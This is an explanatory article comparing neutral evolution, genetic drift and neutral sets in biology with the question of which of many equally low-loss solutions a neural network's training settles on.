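# Neutral evolution and genetic drift as models for explaining which solution a neural network learns

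## Equally good solutions and how they might be explained

Neutral evolution is genetic change that doesn't affect how well organisms survive and reproduce. Biologists use it to explain why a species carries one variant of a gene rather than another that works equally well. Neural networks, the mathematical systems behind language models and most other current AI, raise a similar question. Training adjusts a network until it makes few errors, but a vast number of different networks make equally few. The fact that training reduces errors doesn't explain why a particular run ends at one of these networks rather than another.

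### Training and what it leaves open

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. The network's parameters are the strengths of the connections between neurons, along with a few other adjustable numbers. They start at random values, called the network's initialisation. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) describes how a language model is then trained through trillions of tiny changes to its connections as it repeatedly predicts the next word in a text.

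The loss guides those changes. A formula scores each training example by comparing the network's output with the right answer, typically giving zero when they match and a positive number when they do not. The loss is the average of these scores over the training set. The usual way to lower it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD picks a small random batch of examples and calculates, for each parameter, how steeply the batch's average score would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the score. The update replaces w with w − ηg, where w is the list of parameters, g is the list of slopes (the gradient) and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Another batch would give a somewhat different g, and the difference between a random batch's step and the step the whole training set would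 give is called gradient noise. Two runs on the same data can therefore diverge because they start from different random parameters or use the examples in a different order.

A model with two parameters shows how different parameter values can fit the data equally well. Suppose the model outputs a·b·x and the target for every training example is four times the input x. The loss is zero whenever a·b = 4, so (a, b) can be (4, 1), (2, 2), (8, 0.5) or (−1, −4), and each pair turns an input of 3 into 12. The solutions form a curve, and nothing in the data favours one point on it over another. Where training stops depends on the initial values of a and b and on how training changes them.

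Large networks also have many ways to change their weights without changing the function they compute. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. In a network of two purely linear layers, multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix and the second's by the inverse leaves the function unchanged, and a·b·x is the smallest case of this. Many practical networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. Doubling every weight into such a neuron and halving every weight out of it leaves the function unchanged, as does swapping two neurons of a layer along with their connections. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 factorial orderings, a number with 507 digits, and all of them compute the same function.

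### Three grades of neutrality

A difference between two networks is neutral if it leaves the loss unchanged. This definition covers cases with very different consequences.

In the mildest case, the parameters differ but the function is the same on all inputs, as with (4, 1) and (2, 2), so no test that compares only outputs can tell the two apart. For some kinds of network, mathematicians have proved that a few operations, such as swapping neurons and flipping signs, account for every such equivalence. Zhao and colleagues report that ReLU networks can have further, hidden equivalences. Two equivalent settings can still respond differently to the same change in a parameter. Adding 0.1 to b makes the model at (4, 1) multiply its input by 4.4, while the model at (2, 2) multiplies it by 4.2. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*,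 show that rescaling a ReLU network can change the measured steepness of the loss around a solution by any amount without changing the network's outputs.

The problem is more serious when two networks compute different functions that agree on the training data. In the XOR task, for example, the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One network with two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Another can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Both are right on all four combinations of 0 and 1, but on the input (0.5, 0.5) the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. If the four combinations are the whole training set, both networks have zero loss, and further training on those examples would not reveal the disagreement. Such pairs arise in practice. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear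 Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starts and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions.

The number of functions that fit a training set perfectly can grow very quickly with the number of possible inputs. Seven yes-or-no inputs give 128 combinations. If the training set covers half of them, 2⁶⁴ different yes-or-no functions, about 18 billion billion, fit it perfectly but differ on the remaining combinations. Zhang and colleagues use the biologists' word "neutral" for this situation, and their "training set neutral space" contains every parameter setting with zero error on the training set. These settings all label every training example correctly, but their loss can differ, so they are neutral with respect to error but not necessarily with respect to loss.

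Networks with nearly the same training loss can generalise very differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 copies of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Only the initialisation and the order of the data varied, and the final losses all fell within a 5% band. Each copy was then trained on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The median copy scored 0.89 on new examples of the same kind. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the copies that failed had fitted the unmixed examples as well as those that succeeded. The original loss was a poor guide to which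 copies would generalise best, as only 2 of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the top 15. The losses were not exactly equal, and lower loss was weakly correlated with better generalisation (−0.41), but loss accounts for only about a sixth of the variation.

Two networks can also produce the same outputs by different internal mechanisms. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. One network was evolved in Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by SGD with the finished picture as its target. Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture, and these pictures differ dramatically between the two networks. In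 the SGD network, information that belongs together is split into disconnected pieces and mixed with unrelated functions, while the evolved network is mostly free of these problems. Because the two networks came from different procedures, the comparison doesn't show how often SGD alone would produce both kinds.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. The researchers trained networks to add numbers modulo 31 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 31). Standard training produced networks that effectively used about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, measured by how evenly the strength of outgoing connections was spread. Rescaling the gradients to be the same size for every neuron raised this to about 254. Both versions add by treating numbers as angles on a circle, and their training losses agree within a few percent. Yet the spread-out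 version withstands the deletion of neurons better, while the concentrated one adapts to subtraction about twice as fast. Rescaling also lowered accuracy on new sums from 0.998 to 0.976, so the change was close to neutral on the training examples but slightly harmful on new ones.

In that experiment, circuit size depended on the learning rule and varied little between runs with different random seeds. A feature can therefore have almost no effect on the loss and still have a systematic cause, so neutrality alone is not evidence that it arose by chance.

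Whether two mechanisms count as different also depends on how finely one describes them. Researchers had distinguished two ways that networks perform modular addition, called "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, despite their low-level differences.

### Selection, drift and the habit of looking for benefits

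In biology, a genotype is an organism's genetic makeup, and its fitness is the average number of surviving offspring its carriers leave. Natural selection is the tendency of fitter variants to become more common because their carriers leave more offspring. Mutations are changes in the genetic material, usually copying errors, that produce new variants whether or not they are useful.

Genetic drift is random change in how common the variants in a population are, and it happens because a finite population leaves a finite sample of offspring. For example, a population might have five green beetles and five brown ones, with colour making no difference to fitness. The next generation may by luck contain six green and four brown. Nothing pulls the numbers back to five and five, and after enough generations one colour will have vanished, even though the surviving colour has no advantage.

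In a rough analogy between evolution and training, the parameters correspond to the genotype, the function they compute to the phenotype (the organism's actual form and behaviour), and low loss to high fitness. The analogy is only rough because evolution acts on a population and mutations arise regardless of their benefit, whereas SGD changes a single network in steps computed to lower the loss.

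An adaptationist explanation explains a feature by the benefit that led selection to favour it. Such explanations are often correct, but Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, objected to using them automatically. Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, whose dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Setting a dome on rounded arches always creates these spaces, and the artists at St Mark's filled them with mosaics. Each of the four shows an evangelist above a man who represents a biblical river. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might suppose the spaces exist to hold them.

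Beyond the metaphor, they argued that biologists divide an organism into traits, invent a benefit for each, and invent another when the first fails. In one of their examples, a researcher named Barash placed a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests on three occasions and found that the resident male attacked it, and his own mate, less and less. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals most fiercely before the eggs are laid. But the males may have learned that the stuffed bird was a dummy, and Barash never ran the obvious check of showing it for the first time after laying. Another team repeated the work on a related species, found no such aggression towards mates, and proposed a new adaptive story that covered both results.

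Biologists still argue over the paper. Ernst Mayr and other defenders of adaptationism replied that the search for benefits had been extremely productive and that the case for the alternatives was weak. *Splendor and misery of adaptation*, an essay sympathetic to neutral explanations, calls Gould and Lewontin's argument "purely qualitative", which is fair because the paper names alternatives without estimating how often each is true. Their lasting demand is only that a plausible benefit should not count as evidence until someone has tested it against other explanations.

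People who study trained networks can fall into the same habit. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, warned of "just-so stories" about networks in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, while granting that SGD is not literally evolution. Her best example, which she gave to Quanta Magazine, comes from image classifiers. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, but when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved. This contradicts the adaptationist reading that the network needs these neurons. The neurons were not neutral either, because preventing a neutral feature from forming would have left performance unchanged.

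### By-products and neutral variants

Selection favours neither spandrels nor neutral variants for their own sake, but the two differ. A spandrel is a by-product that has to be there once the arches are, whereas a neutral variant is one of several equally fit alternatives, any of which could have occurred. Gould and Lewontin list by-products of selection on other parts of the body separately from genetic drift, and also from cases where selection favours solving a problem but does not favour one available solution over another. Their example of such a case is *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail that evolves white, thick, squat shells on windy coasts. It has at least two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. Selection explains why the shells are white and thick, but not why different islands have different combinations.

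Gould and Lewontin wrote about organisms, but the distinction between by-products and neutral variants also applies to the model a·b·x. Minimising the loss requires ab = 4, so a and b have the same sign in every solution, and that shared sign is a spandrel. Whether a is 4 or 2 is neutral. To explain a by-product, one has to find the favoured feature and show how the by-product follows from it. The philosophical essay *Consciousness at sea* points out that this is demanding. A neutral variant has no such link to a favoured feature, so its explanation has to come from chance, the starting point, the number of ways each alternative can arise, or a bias in the process of change itself.

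What follows covers only neutral variants, which are features of a trained network that make no difference to the loss. Can the biology of neutral change explain why a network has them?

Evolutionary biology offers three candidate models. Motoo Kimura's 1968 neutral theory attributes most molecular change to drift among variants of equal fitness. Work on neutral sets, each made up of all the genotypes that produce the same phenotype, explains which phenotype evolves by how many genotypes produce it. Constructive neutral evolution describes how complexity can grow through neutral steps that create dependencies, which selection then preserves.

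Researchers disagree about three things when applying these models to neural networks. The first is whether gradient noise is a form of genetic drift or only resembles it. The second is whether training wanders aimlessly or is pushed steadily in one direction where the loss does not change. The third is what repeated training runs show, particularly whether networks with different random initializations arrive at the same solution or keep lasting traces of where they started.

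## Kimura's neutral theory and the case for drift

The neutral theory was a radical proposal when the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura introduced it in 1968. Biologists in the 1950s and 1960s attributed almost all evolutionary change to natural selection, according to *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on* (Jensen, Payseur and colleagues, 2019). Kimura accepted that selection produces adaptations and removes harmful mutations, but he argued that most lasting molecular changes are neutral.

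### A rate that seemed too fast for selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA, which is a long string of paired chemical letters called nucleotides. Most of the genes that biologists could study in the 1960s specify proteins, which are chains of amino acids. Three nucleotide pairs specify each amino acid. A substitution happens when a new variant replaces the old one throughout a species.

In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Kimura averaged the rates of change in three proteins and found about one substitution every 28 million years for a chain of 100 amino acids. Encoding such a chain takes 300 nucleotide pairs. A mammal's genome has about 4 billion pairs, enough for some 13 million chains of that length. If the whole genome changed at this rate, a species would complete one substitution about every two years.

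J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, had estimated that selection could manage only about one substitution per 300 generations. Selection replaces an old variant through the deaths, or failures to reproduce, of the individuals that carry it. Haldane estimated that a complete replacement requires deaths equal to about 30 times the population, and that a species can withstand losing about a tenth of its population this way in each generation, so a replacement takes about 300 generations. A neutral variant can replace another without any such deaths, so Kimura concluded that most substitutions must be neutral or almost neutral.

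In 1969, Jack King and Thomas Jukes reached the same conclusion as Kimura but disputed his arithmetic. Sandwalk's *Non-Darwinian Evolution in 1969* (2013) reprints their objections at length. They used more proteins and got an average rate of change five times Kimura's. If all human DNA changed at that rate through neutral mutations, every sperm and egg would carry nearly 60 new neutral changes to amino acids. About 4% of nucleotide changes create a signal that cuts a protein short, so each sperm and egg would also carry about three of those, which no organism could survive.

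King and Jukes concluded that most DNA does not specify proteins. With 40,000 genes of 1,000 nucleotide pairs each, genes make up 1% of the genome, and the rate falls to one amino acid substitution every 50 years. They also thought it unlikely that more than about 10% of mutations are neutral. This is compatible with the theory because harmful mutations disappear without becoming substitutions, so neutral mutations can be a small minority of all mutations and still supply most substitutions.

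According to the historians Dietrich and Aronson, King and Jukes believed that no species could sustain even one substitution every 50 years by natural selection. Kern and Hahn argued in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018) that correcting the number of protein-coding sites is enough to remove the conflict between Kimura's rate and Haldane's limit. Their figure of 30 million nucleotide pairs slows Kimura's rate to about one substitution every 230 years, and they give Haldane's limit as one every 300 years. But Kimura reports the limit as one substitution every 300 generations, which is 1,200 years for a mammal with a four-year generation, so a fivefold gap remains.

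The limit is the weaker part of the argument. John Maynard Smith and John Sved objected in 1968 that it was too strict. If selection removes the individuals with the most unfavourable variants, for example, a single death counts towards many replacements at once. In 1971 Joseph Felsenstein showed that the maximum rate varies by orders of magnitude, depending on how common the useful variant is at the start and how many offspring each parent has. Kimura's conclusion therefore needs other support, and the best comes from calculating the effects of random sampling alone.

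### Drift as repeated sampling

The standard model of drift is the Wright–Fisher model, named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies. The model forms each new generation by drawing 2N copies at random from the parents' copies, and the same copy can be drawn more than once. Most simulations that follow a population forward in time still use this scheme, according to *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* (Johri, Pouyet and Charlesworth, 2026).

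If a variant makes up a fraction p of the copies, its fraction in the next generation is p on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/2N. For a variant at 50%, the typical change (one standard deviation) is about 11 percentage points in a population of 10 and 0.35 points in a population of 10,000. In real populations, family sizes vary and the number of individuals changes over time, so biologists replace N with the effective population size, the size of an ideal population that would drift equally strongly.

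As with the beetles, these small changes add up. After 1,000 generations, the standard deviation in the population of 10,000 has also grown to about 11 points. Suppose that 100 separate populations start with the variant at 30%. The average frequency stays near 30%, but the individual frequencies diverge until each population has either lost the variant or fixed it, meaning that every copy of the gene is that variant. The model predicts that about 30 populations will fix it, but not which ones.

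A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N. If it is neutral, it has the same chance as every other copy of becoming the ancestor of all copies in the distant future, so its probability of fixation is 1/(2N). With N = 10,000, that is one in 20,000. Neutral mutations that become fixed take about 4N generations on average, or 40,000 in this example.

The rate of neutral substitution does not depend on population size. Let μ be the rate at which neutral mutations arise in one copy of a gene per generation. The population produces 2Nμ of them each generation, and each fixes with probability 1/(2N), so the substitution rate is 2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ. If μ is one in 100,000, a population of 10,000 produces a new neutral mutation every five generations, and one in 20,000 fixes. A population of a million produces 20 per generation, but only one in 2 million fixes. Both complete one substitution per 100,000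 generations on average.

If beneficial mutations drove substitution instead, the rate would be about 4Nsμ, where s is the size of the advantage and μ counts only beneficial mutations. The rate would vary with population size and the opportunities for improvement. Proteins do change at a roughly steady rate, and in 1971 Kimura and his colleague Tomoko Ohta called this probably the strongest evidence for the theory. Later analyses found the rate less steady than they had believed. Galtier (2024), in *Half a Century of Controversy*, also recounts John Gillespie's argument that several selection-driven models would produce only modest departures from a steady rate, so a roughly steady rate is weak evidence for either side.

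Differences between parts of a protein are better evidence. The surface of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, changes almost ten times as fast as the pockets that hold its iron. Fibrinopeptides, fragments with little or no function, change extremely fast. The neutral theory explains this simply, because more mutations are neutral where the exact sequence matters less. A defender of selection can answer that small changes to less critical parts are more likely to be improvements, but then has to explain why improvements keep arising in fragments that have so little function.

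### How small a difference counts as neutral

Few mutations have exactly no effect. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, took up a problem that Fisher had first treated quantitatively in 1922: how selection and chance together decide whether a mutation succeeds. If one copy of a new mutation changes fitness by s and two copies change it by 2s, its probability of fixation is

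(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where e is about 2.718 and s is negative for a harmful mutation. For an ideal population with N = 10,000 this gives:

| Effect on fitness, s | Probability of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 40 times as likely |
| 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 1.02 times as likely |
| 0 | 0.00005 | the same |
| −0.0001 | 0.0000037 | 0.07 times as likely |
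| −0.001 | less than 10⁻²⁰ | practically impossible |

A mutation with an advantage of 0.001 is far more likely than a neutral one to spread through the whole population, but it still disappears 499 times in 500, usually while it is rare. An advantage of 0.000001 makes so little difference that the mutation is neutral for most purposes.

The product 4Ns determines which case applies. When it is well above 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the probability is about 2s, whatever the population size. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* finds the same value in very large populations under several models of how population size changes. When 4Ns is close to zero, s cancels and the probability is about 1/(2N), as for a neutral mutation.

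Ohta built the nearly neutral theory on this relationship in 1973. She argued that many mutations are slightly harmful and that population size determines whether they behave as neutral. A mutation with s = −0.0001 fixes 81% as often as a neutral one when N is 1,000, 7% as often when N is 10,000, and practically never when N is 100,000.

Her theory helped explain why proteins change about as fast per year in species with long generations as in other species. Because μ is a rate per generation, long generations should make this change slower. But species with long generations tend to have small populations, in which more slightly harmful mutations can fix, and this can offset the slower turnover. The theory also predicts that small populations accumulate more amino acid changes relative to synonymous changes, which alter the DNA but not the amino acid. Galtier reports extensive evidence for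 this in plants and animals, from studies that use traits such as body size and longevity as rough guides to population size.

Michael Lynch applied the same reasoning to the machinery of cells. Selection can improve the accuracy of DNA copying, for example, only while each further improvement has an advantage large enough to overcome drift, roughly 1/(4N) or more. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier, and it can explain why a trait stops short of its best possible value even though stopping there has no benefit. The barrier is an advantage of about 0.000025 for an effective population of 10,000 and 0.0000000025 for one of 100 million, so larger populations should have more finely tuned machinery. Studies of gene expression and of how cells edit the messages copied from genes tend to fit this prediction. Lynch also attributed the large genomes of complex organisms to their small populations,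 but the evidence for this is mixed. Genome size follows population size in some comparisons of animals but not in others.

### Many sites and single outcomes

Suppose that one species has the nucleotide G at a position where a related species has A, and that both work equally well. Given a mutation rate and a length of time, the neutral theory gives the probability of such a difference. According to the theory, the first species has G rather than A only because of the series of accidents that determined which individuals left offspring.

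The neutral theory makes testable predictions about many positions taken together. If all the positions in some part of a protein are equally free to change, and they have averaged one change each, the number of changes per position should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. About 37% of positions should have no changes, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more.

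King and Jukes used this kind of comparison to support their case. According to *Molecular Evolution Activities*, the geneticist Bryan Clarke objected in 1970 that they had first removed "an arbitrary number" of positions that never vary. Some of those positions probably could not change without harm and so did not belong in a neutral class. But if researchers choose the number to remove that gives the best fit, the fit is no longer evidence of neutrality.

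### Neutrality as a null hypothesis

Biologists also use neutral models as null hypotheses, default explanations that the data must contradict before anyone infers selection. In Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018), Hahn said these models are popular partly because biologists can apply them without knowing how strong selection is or how mutations interact.

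John McDonald and Martin Kreitman devised one of the most widely used tests in 1991. It compares amino acid changes with synonymous changes, both within a species and between two species. These invented counts show how it works:

| | Amino acid changes | Synonymous changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants within a species | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Fixed differences between species | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |

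Under the neutral model, the variants within a species are mutations drifting toward loss or fixation, and the fixed differences are earlier mutations that drifted to fixation. The two rows should therefore have about the same ratio. Strongly harmful mutations hardly affect either row, because selection removes them quickly. Beneficial mutations spread too fast to add much to the variants within a species, but they do add to the fixed differences.

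With 60 synonymous differences and a ratio of 0.5, the neutral model predicts 30 amino acid differences between the species. The table has 60, so positive selection fixed an estimated 30 of them, or half. A mismatch this large would occur about 3% of the time if the true ratios were equal, according to a standard chi-squared test.

The result is an estimated share and does not identify which 30 of the 60 changes were beneficial. The estimate can also be too low or too high. Slightly harmful variants raise the count within a species but seldom become fixed, so the estimate misses some adaptation. If the population was much smaller in the past, more of these variants will have become fixed, and the excess can be mistaken for adaptation.

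A gene may have evolved under selection even if the test does not reject neutrality, because small samples often cannot reveal a real difference. Kern and Hahn point out that if biologists instead used a model of positive selection as the null hypothesis, they should not take a failure to reject it as evidence for selection.

### Fifty years of dispute

Kern and Hahn accept that neutral mutations exist and that neutral models are useful, but they reject the neutral theory. They define the theory as the claim that differences between species come from neutral substitutions, and that variation within species reflects a balance between new mutations and drift. They dispute the first part by citing McDonald–Kreitman-type tests, which suggest that positive selection fixed about half of all amino acid substitutions in two species of fruit fly.

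Kern and Hahn dispute the second claim by pointing out that many plants and animals have less genetic variation in parts of the genome with little recombination, the shuffling of DNA between an individual's two copies of a chromosome. When a useful mutation spreads, neighbouring variants spread with it and displace their alternatives. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it removes neighbouring variants too. Recombination limits how far along the chromosome these effects reach. Kern and Hahn conclude that selection on nearby DNA disturbs neutral variants almost everywhere, so the balance that Kimura assumed does not exist.

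Jensen and colleagues reply that this definition of the theory is too narrow. The fruit fly estimates mostly concern protein-coding DNA, which makes up less than 2% of the human genome, and they hold that the vast majority of fixed differences across the genome are neutral or nearly so. Selection on neighbouring sites reduces variation but does not change a neutral mutation's probability of fixation, so the neutral substitution rate remains μ. To a first approximation, this selection lowers the effective population size of a region, which makes drift there stronger. They also cite studies of humans and fruit flies in which the removal of harmful mutations explained the pattern of variation better than the spread of useful ones.

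Their modern version of the theory treats drift, the removal of harmful mutations, and changes in population size as the background, and beneficial mutations as rare additions to it. This version is easier to defend partly because it claims less. It no longer says that the effects of selection on neighbouring DNA can be ignored, which *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?*, a review of the fruit fly evidence, had listed among the theory's claims.

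Much of this dispute is about what "neutral theory" means. Galtier judges that the evidence has refuted the early claim that most observable amino acid changes are neutral, but has shown beyond doubt that drift is important in protein evolution. Estimates of the share of amino acid changes that are adaptive range from almost zero to about 90%, depending partly on the genes and methods.

Genetic variation within species differs far less from one species to another than population size does, contrary to what Kimura's model predicts. This mismatch is known as Lewontin's paradox. In the model, the chance that an individual's two copies of a gene differ is 4Nμ/(4Nμ + 1). With Kimura's figure of 0.000015 for μ, an effective population of only 2,300 would give the 12% that researchers had measured in fruit flies, while a population of 100 million would give more than 99.9%. Repeated population crashes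 could explain the mismatch within the neutral theory. Selection on neighbouring DNA could also explain it, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Adaptation and drift are not the only possible explanations for a pattern in the genome. In mammals and birds, the nucleotides G and C are much more common in some regions of the genome than in others, mainly because of a bias in recombination. An individual with G or C at a position on one chromosome, and A or T on the other, passes on the G or C more than half the time. G and C therefore spread as if they were useful, for reasons unrelated to the organism's fitness. For years, some biologists had explained the pattern as an adaptation to warm blood.

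### A warning from ecology

Stephen Hubbell adapted Kimura's framework to ecology in a 2001 book. In his model, species take the place of gene variants, and individuals of all competing species, such as the trees in a forest, have the same chances of reproducing, dying, migrating and giving rise to new species. Chance determines which species become common. According to *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, the model reproduces rank-abundance curves, which plot how common each species is from the most abundant to the rarest, for a wide variety of communities.

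A rank-abundance curve leaves out the species' names, so the fit did not show that the species were equivalent. The curves could look the same whether one kind of tree dominated every plot of a forest because the soil suited it or a different kind dominated each plot by luck. Quanta Magazine's *How Neutral Theory Altered Ideas About Biodiversity* reports that the theory has generally been poor at predicting the composition of ecosystems, although many ecologists still use it as a null hypothesis. The evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and his colleagues coined the term "neutral syndrome" for dismissing selection merely because neutrality could have produced a pattern, which is the opposite of the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticised.

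### What a drift explanation of a network would need

The standards that Kimura and his critics applied to drift explanations in biology carry over by analogy to neural networks. A drift explanation of a network's feature needs a neutral class, a set of alternatives with the same loss on a stated set of examples. Researchers should define this class before looking at which alternative training produced, or Clarke's objection will apply to them too. For the model a·b·x with a target of 4x, the class contains every pair (a, b) with ab = 4. Alternatives with slightly different losses might count as nearly neutral, but only if someone shows that the difference is too small for training to act on, as biologists use 4Ns to do for selection.

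The explanation also needs a random process that moves the network among these alternatives. Gradient noise is the obvious candidate, though whether it counts as drift is disputed. In the a·b·x model, however, it cannot move the network from one solution to another, because once ab = 4, the error on every example is zero and so is the gradient from every batch. Noise can therefore influence where a run ends only before the run reaches the curve ab = 4.

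If the initial values decide which solution a network learns, the closer analogy is a founder effect, a lasting feature that comes from the starting sample. Kimura insisted that founder effects and drift are different, and compared biologists who accepted the first but dismissed the second to people who explain deep valleys by a great flood and reject slow erosion by water. Either effect could matter more in a given network, so researchers need to separate them, for instance by repeating training from the same initialisation with the examples in different orders.

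A drift model of training should predict what share of these repeated runs will end with each alternative, just as the Wright–Fisher model predicts that about 30 of the 100 populations will fix the variant. It should also predict how the spread between runs grows with the number of steps. If batch size corresponds to population size, smaller batches should produce a wider spread. When nearly all runs end with the same alternative, a consistent bias is a more likely cause than drift. Circuit size in the modular addition networks of Sager and colleagues seems to be such a case, since it depended mainly on the learning rule.

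## The case that solutions are chosen by how many settings produce them

Drift favours none of the equally fit variants, so it cannot explain why repeated training runs end with the same one. One possible reason is that some outcomes can arise in more ways than others. Two dice are six times as likely to total seven as twelve, because six combinations make seven and only one makes twelve. Biologists have worked out how this kind of imbalance affects evolution, and a group around the Oxford physicist Ard Louis has applied the idea to neural networks.

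### Neutral sets

In 1970 John Maynard Smith compared the evolution of proteins to a word game. The player changes one letter at a time, and every step has to be a real word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. The words stand for working proteins and the letter changes for mutations. He argued that evolution can reach a new protein only if single mutations link the working proteins into a continuous web. The steps don't have to be improvements. A neutral mutation can leave a species one mutation away from an improvement.

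RNA gave biologists a way to study such webs in detail. It is a chain built from four chemical letters that folds as some of the letters pair with one another, and a computer can predict the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, from the sequence. The sequence serves as the genotype and the structure as the phenotype. All the sequences that fold into one structure form its neutral set. In 1994, Peter Schuster and colleagues found that a few structures are very common and most are rare, and that a series of neutral mutations can often lead to a sequence that shares hardly any letters with the original. Biologists call a neutral set connected in this way a neutral network, a term unrelated to neural networks.

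The sets differ enormously in size. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) folded all 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of 20 letters and obtained only 11,219 structures. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that the most common of these structures has about 10 billion times as many sequences as the rarest, and that the ratio is more than 10⁵⁰ for sequences of 100 letters. This imbalance is known as phenotype bias. It also appears in simplified models of protein folding and of self-assembling molecules, according to *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps*.

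A neutral set may also consist of separate pieces. In RNA, a G–C pair can become G–U and then A–U without breaking, but no series of single mutations can turn it into C–G without breaking the pair. A structure with six pairs therefore has at least 2⁶ = 64 groups of sequences that neutral mutations cannot connect. A population stays in the group where it started, however long it drifts.

### Where a population settles

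All genotypes in a connected neutral set are equally fit, but only very small populations spend equal time on each. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen proved this in 1999 in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*.

An example with five genotypes shows why. One genotype is a hub, which a single mutation can turn into any of the other four, called leaves. Each leaf connects only to the hub. Suppose that every genotype has four possible mutations. All four of the hub's mutations are neutral, but each leaf has one neutral mutation and three lethal ones.

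In a very small population, mutations are so rare that everyone has the same genotype nearly all the time. A lethal mutant dies, while a neutral mutant occasionally takes over and moves the whole population one step. The population therefore behaves like a single walker that tries a random mutation and stays put if the mutation is lethal. This walker moves from the hub to a given leaf with probability 1/4 and returns with the same probability, so it spends a fifth of its time on each genotype. The average number of neutral neighbours is therefore (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6.

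A large population occupies all five genotypes at once. Let h be the hub's share and x the share of each leaf. A quarter of the mutants from each leaf land on the hub, so the hub receives 4 × x/4 = x in total, and each leaf receives h/4 from the hub. The shares stay constant when the arrivals have the same ratio as the shares, so h/x = x/(h/4), which gives h = 2x. A third of the population is then at the hub and a sixth at each leaf. The average number of neutral neighbours is 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2.0.

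The population gathers at the hub because individuals there lose no offspring to lethal mutations, although their own fitness is no higher. For any connected set, the average number of neutral neighbours in a large population is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which genotypes are neighbours. Van Nimwegen and colleagues checked this on a connected set of 51,028 RNA sequences of 18 letters. A sequence in the set has 12.0 neutral neighbours on average, and the theory predicts 15.7 for a large population. Simulated populations reached 15.7 from every starting sequence they tried, as long as the product of population size and mutation rate was large enough. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) points out that Kimura's standard framework does not capture this effect because it assumes that the share of neutral mutations stays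 constant.

A related effect can overcome a difference in fitness. In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues let self-copying computer programs compete and found that, at high mutation rates, slower copiers could beat faster ones if mutations harmed them less. They called this "survival of the flattest" because the winners sit on a broad plateau of fitness, not a narrow peak. Suppose that a fast type leaves 10 offspring and a robust type leaves 8. If 90% of the fast type's offspring and 94% of the robust type's escape harmful mutations, the fast type wins with 9 unharmed offspring to about 7.5. If a higher mutation rate lowers those shares to 40% and 60%, the robust type wins with 4.8 to 4.

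An ordinary training run has no counterpart to either effect. Both need many individuals that leave different numbers of surviving descendants, but SGD changes a single network without copying it or discarding competing networks. If trained networks turn out to tolerate changes to their parameters unusually well, something else must explain it, such as a tendency of SGD itself to move toward flat regions.

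A third kind of walker on the same five genotypes, one that tries only the neutral mutations, would spend half its time at the hub and average 2.5 neutral neighbours. The three cases differ only in how the walker moves, so knowing the size and shape of a neutral set is not enough to predict where a process will end up in it.

### The arrival of the frequent

Neutral sets also affect which phenotypes evolve at all. Selection can favour a phenotype only after mutation has produced it, and mutation produces some far more often than others. Schaper and Louis worked out how long a population has to wait. Suppose that N individuals have genotypes of L letters, that each letter mutates with probability μ per generation, and that a fraction φ of the mutations give the new phenotype. If the population is diverse, half of all such populations will have found the phenotype after

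T = ln 2 / (N·L·μ·φ)

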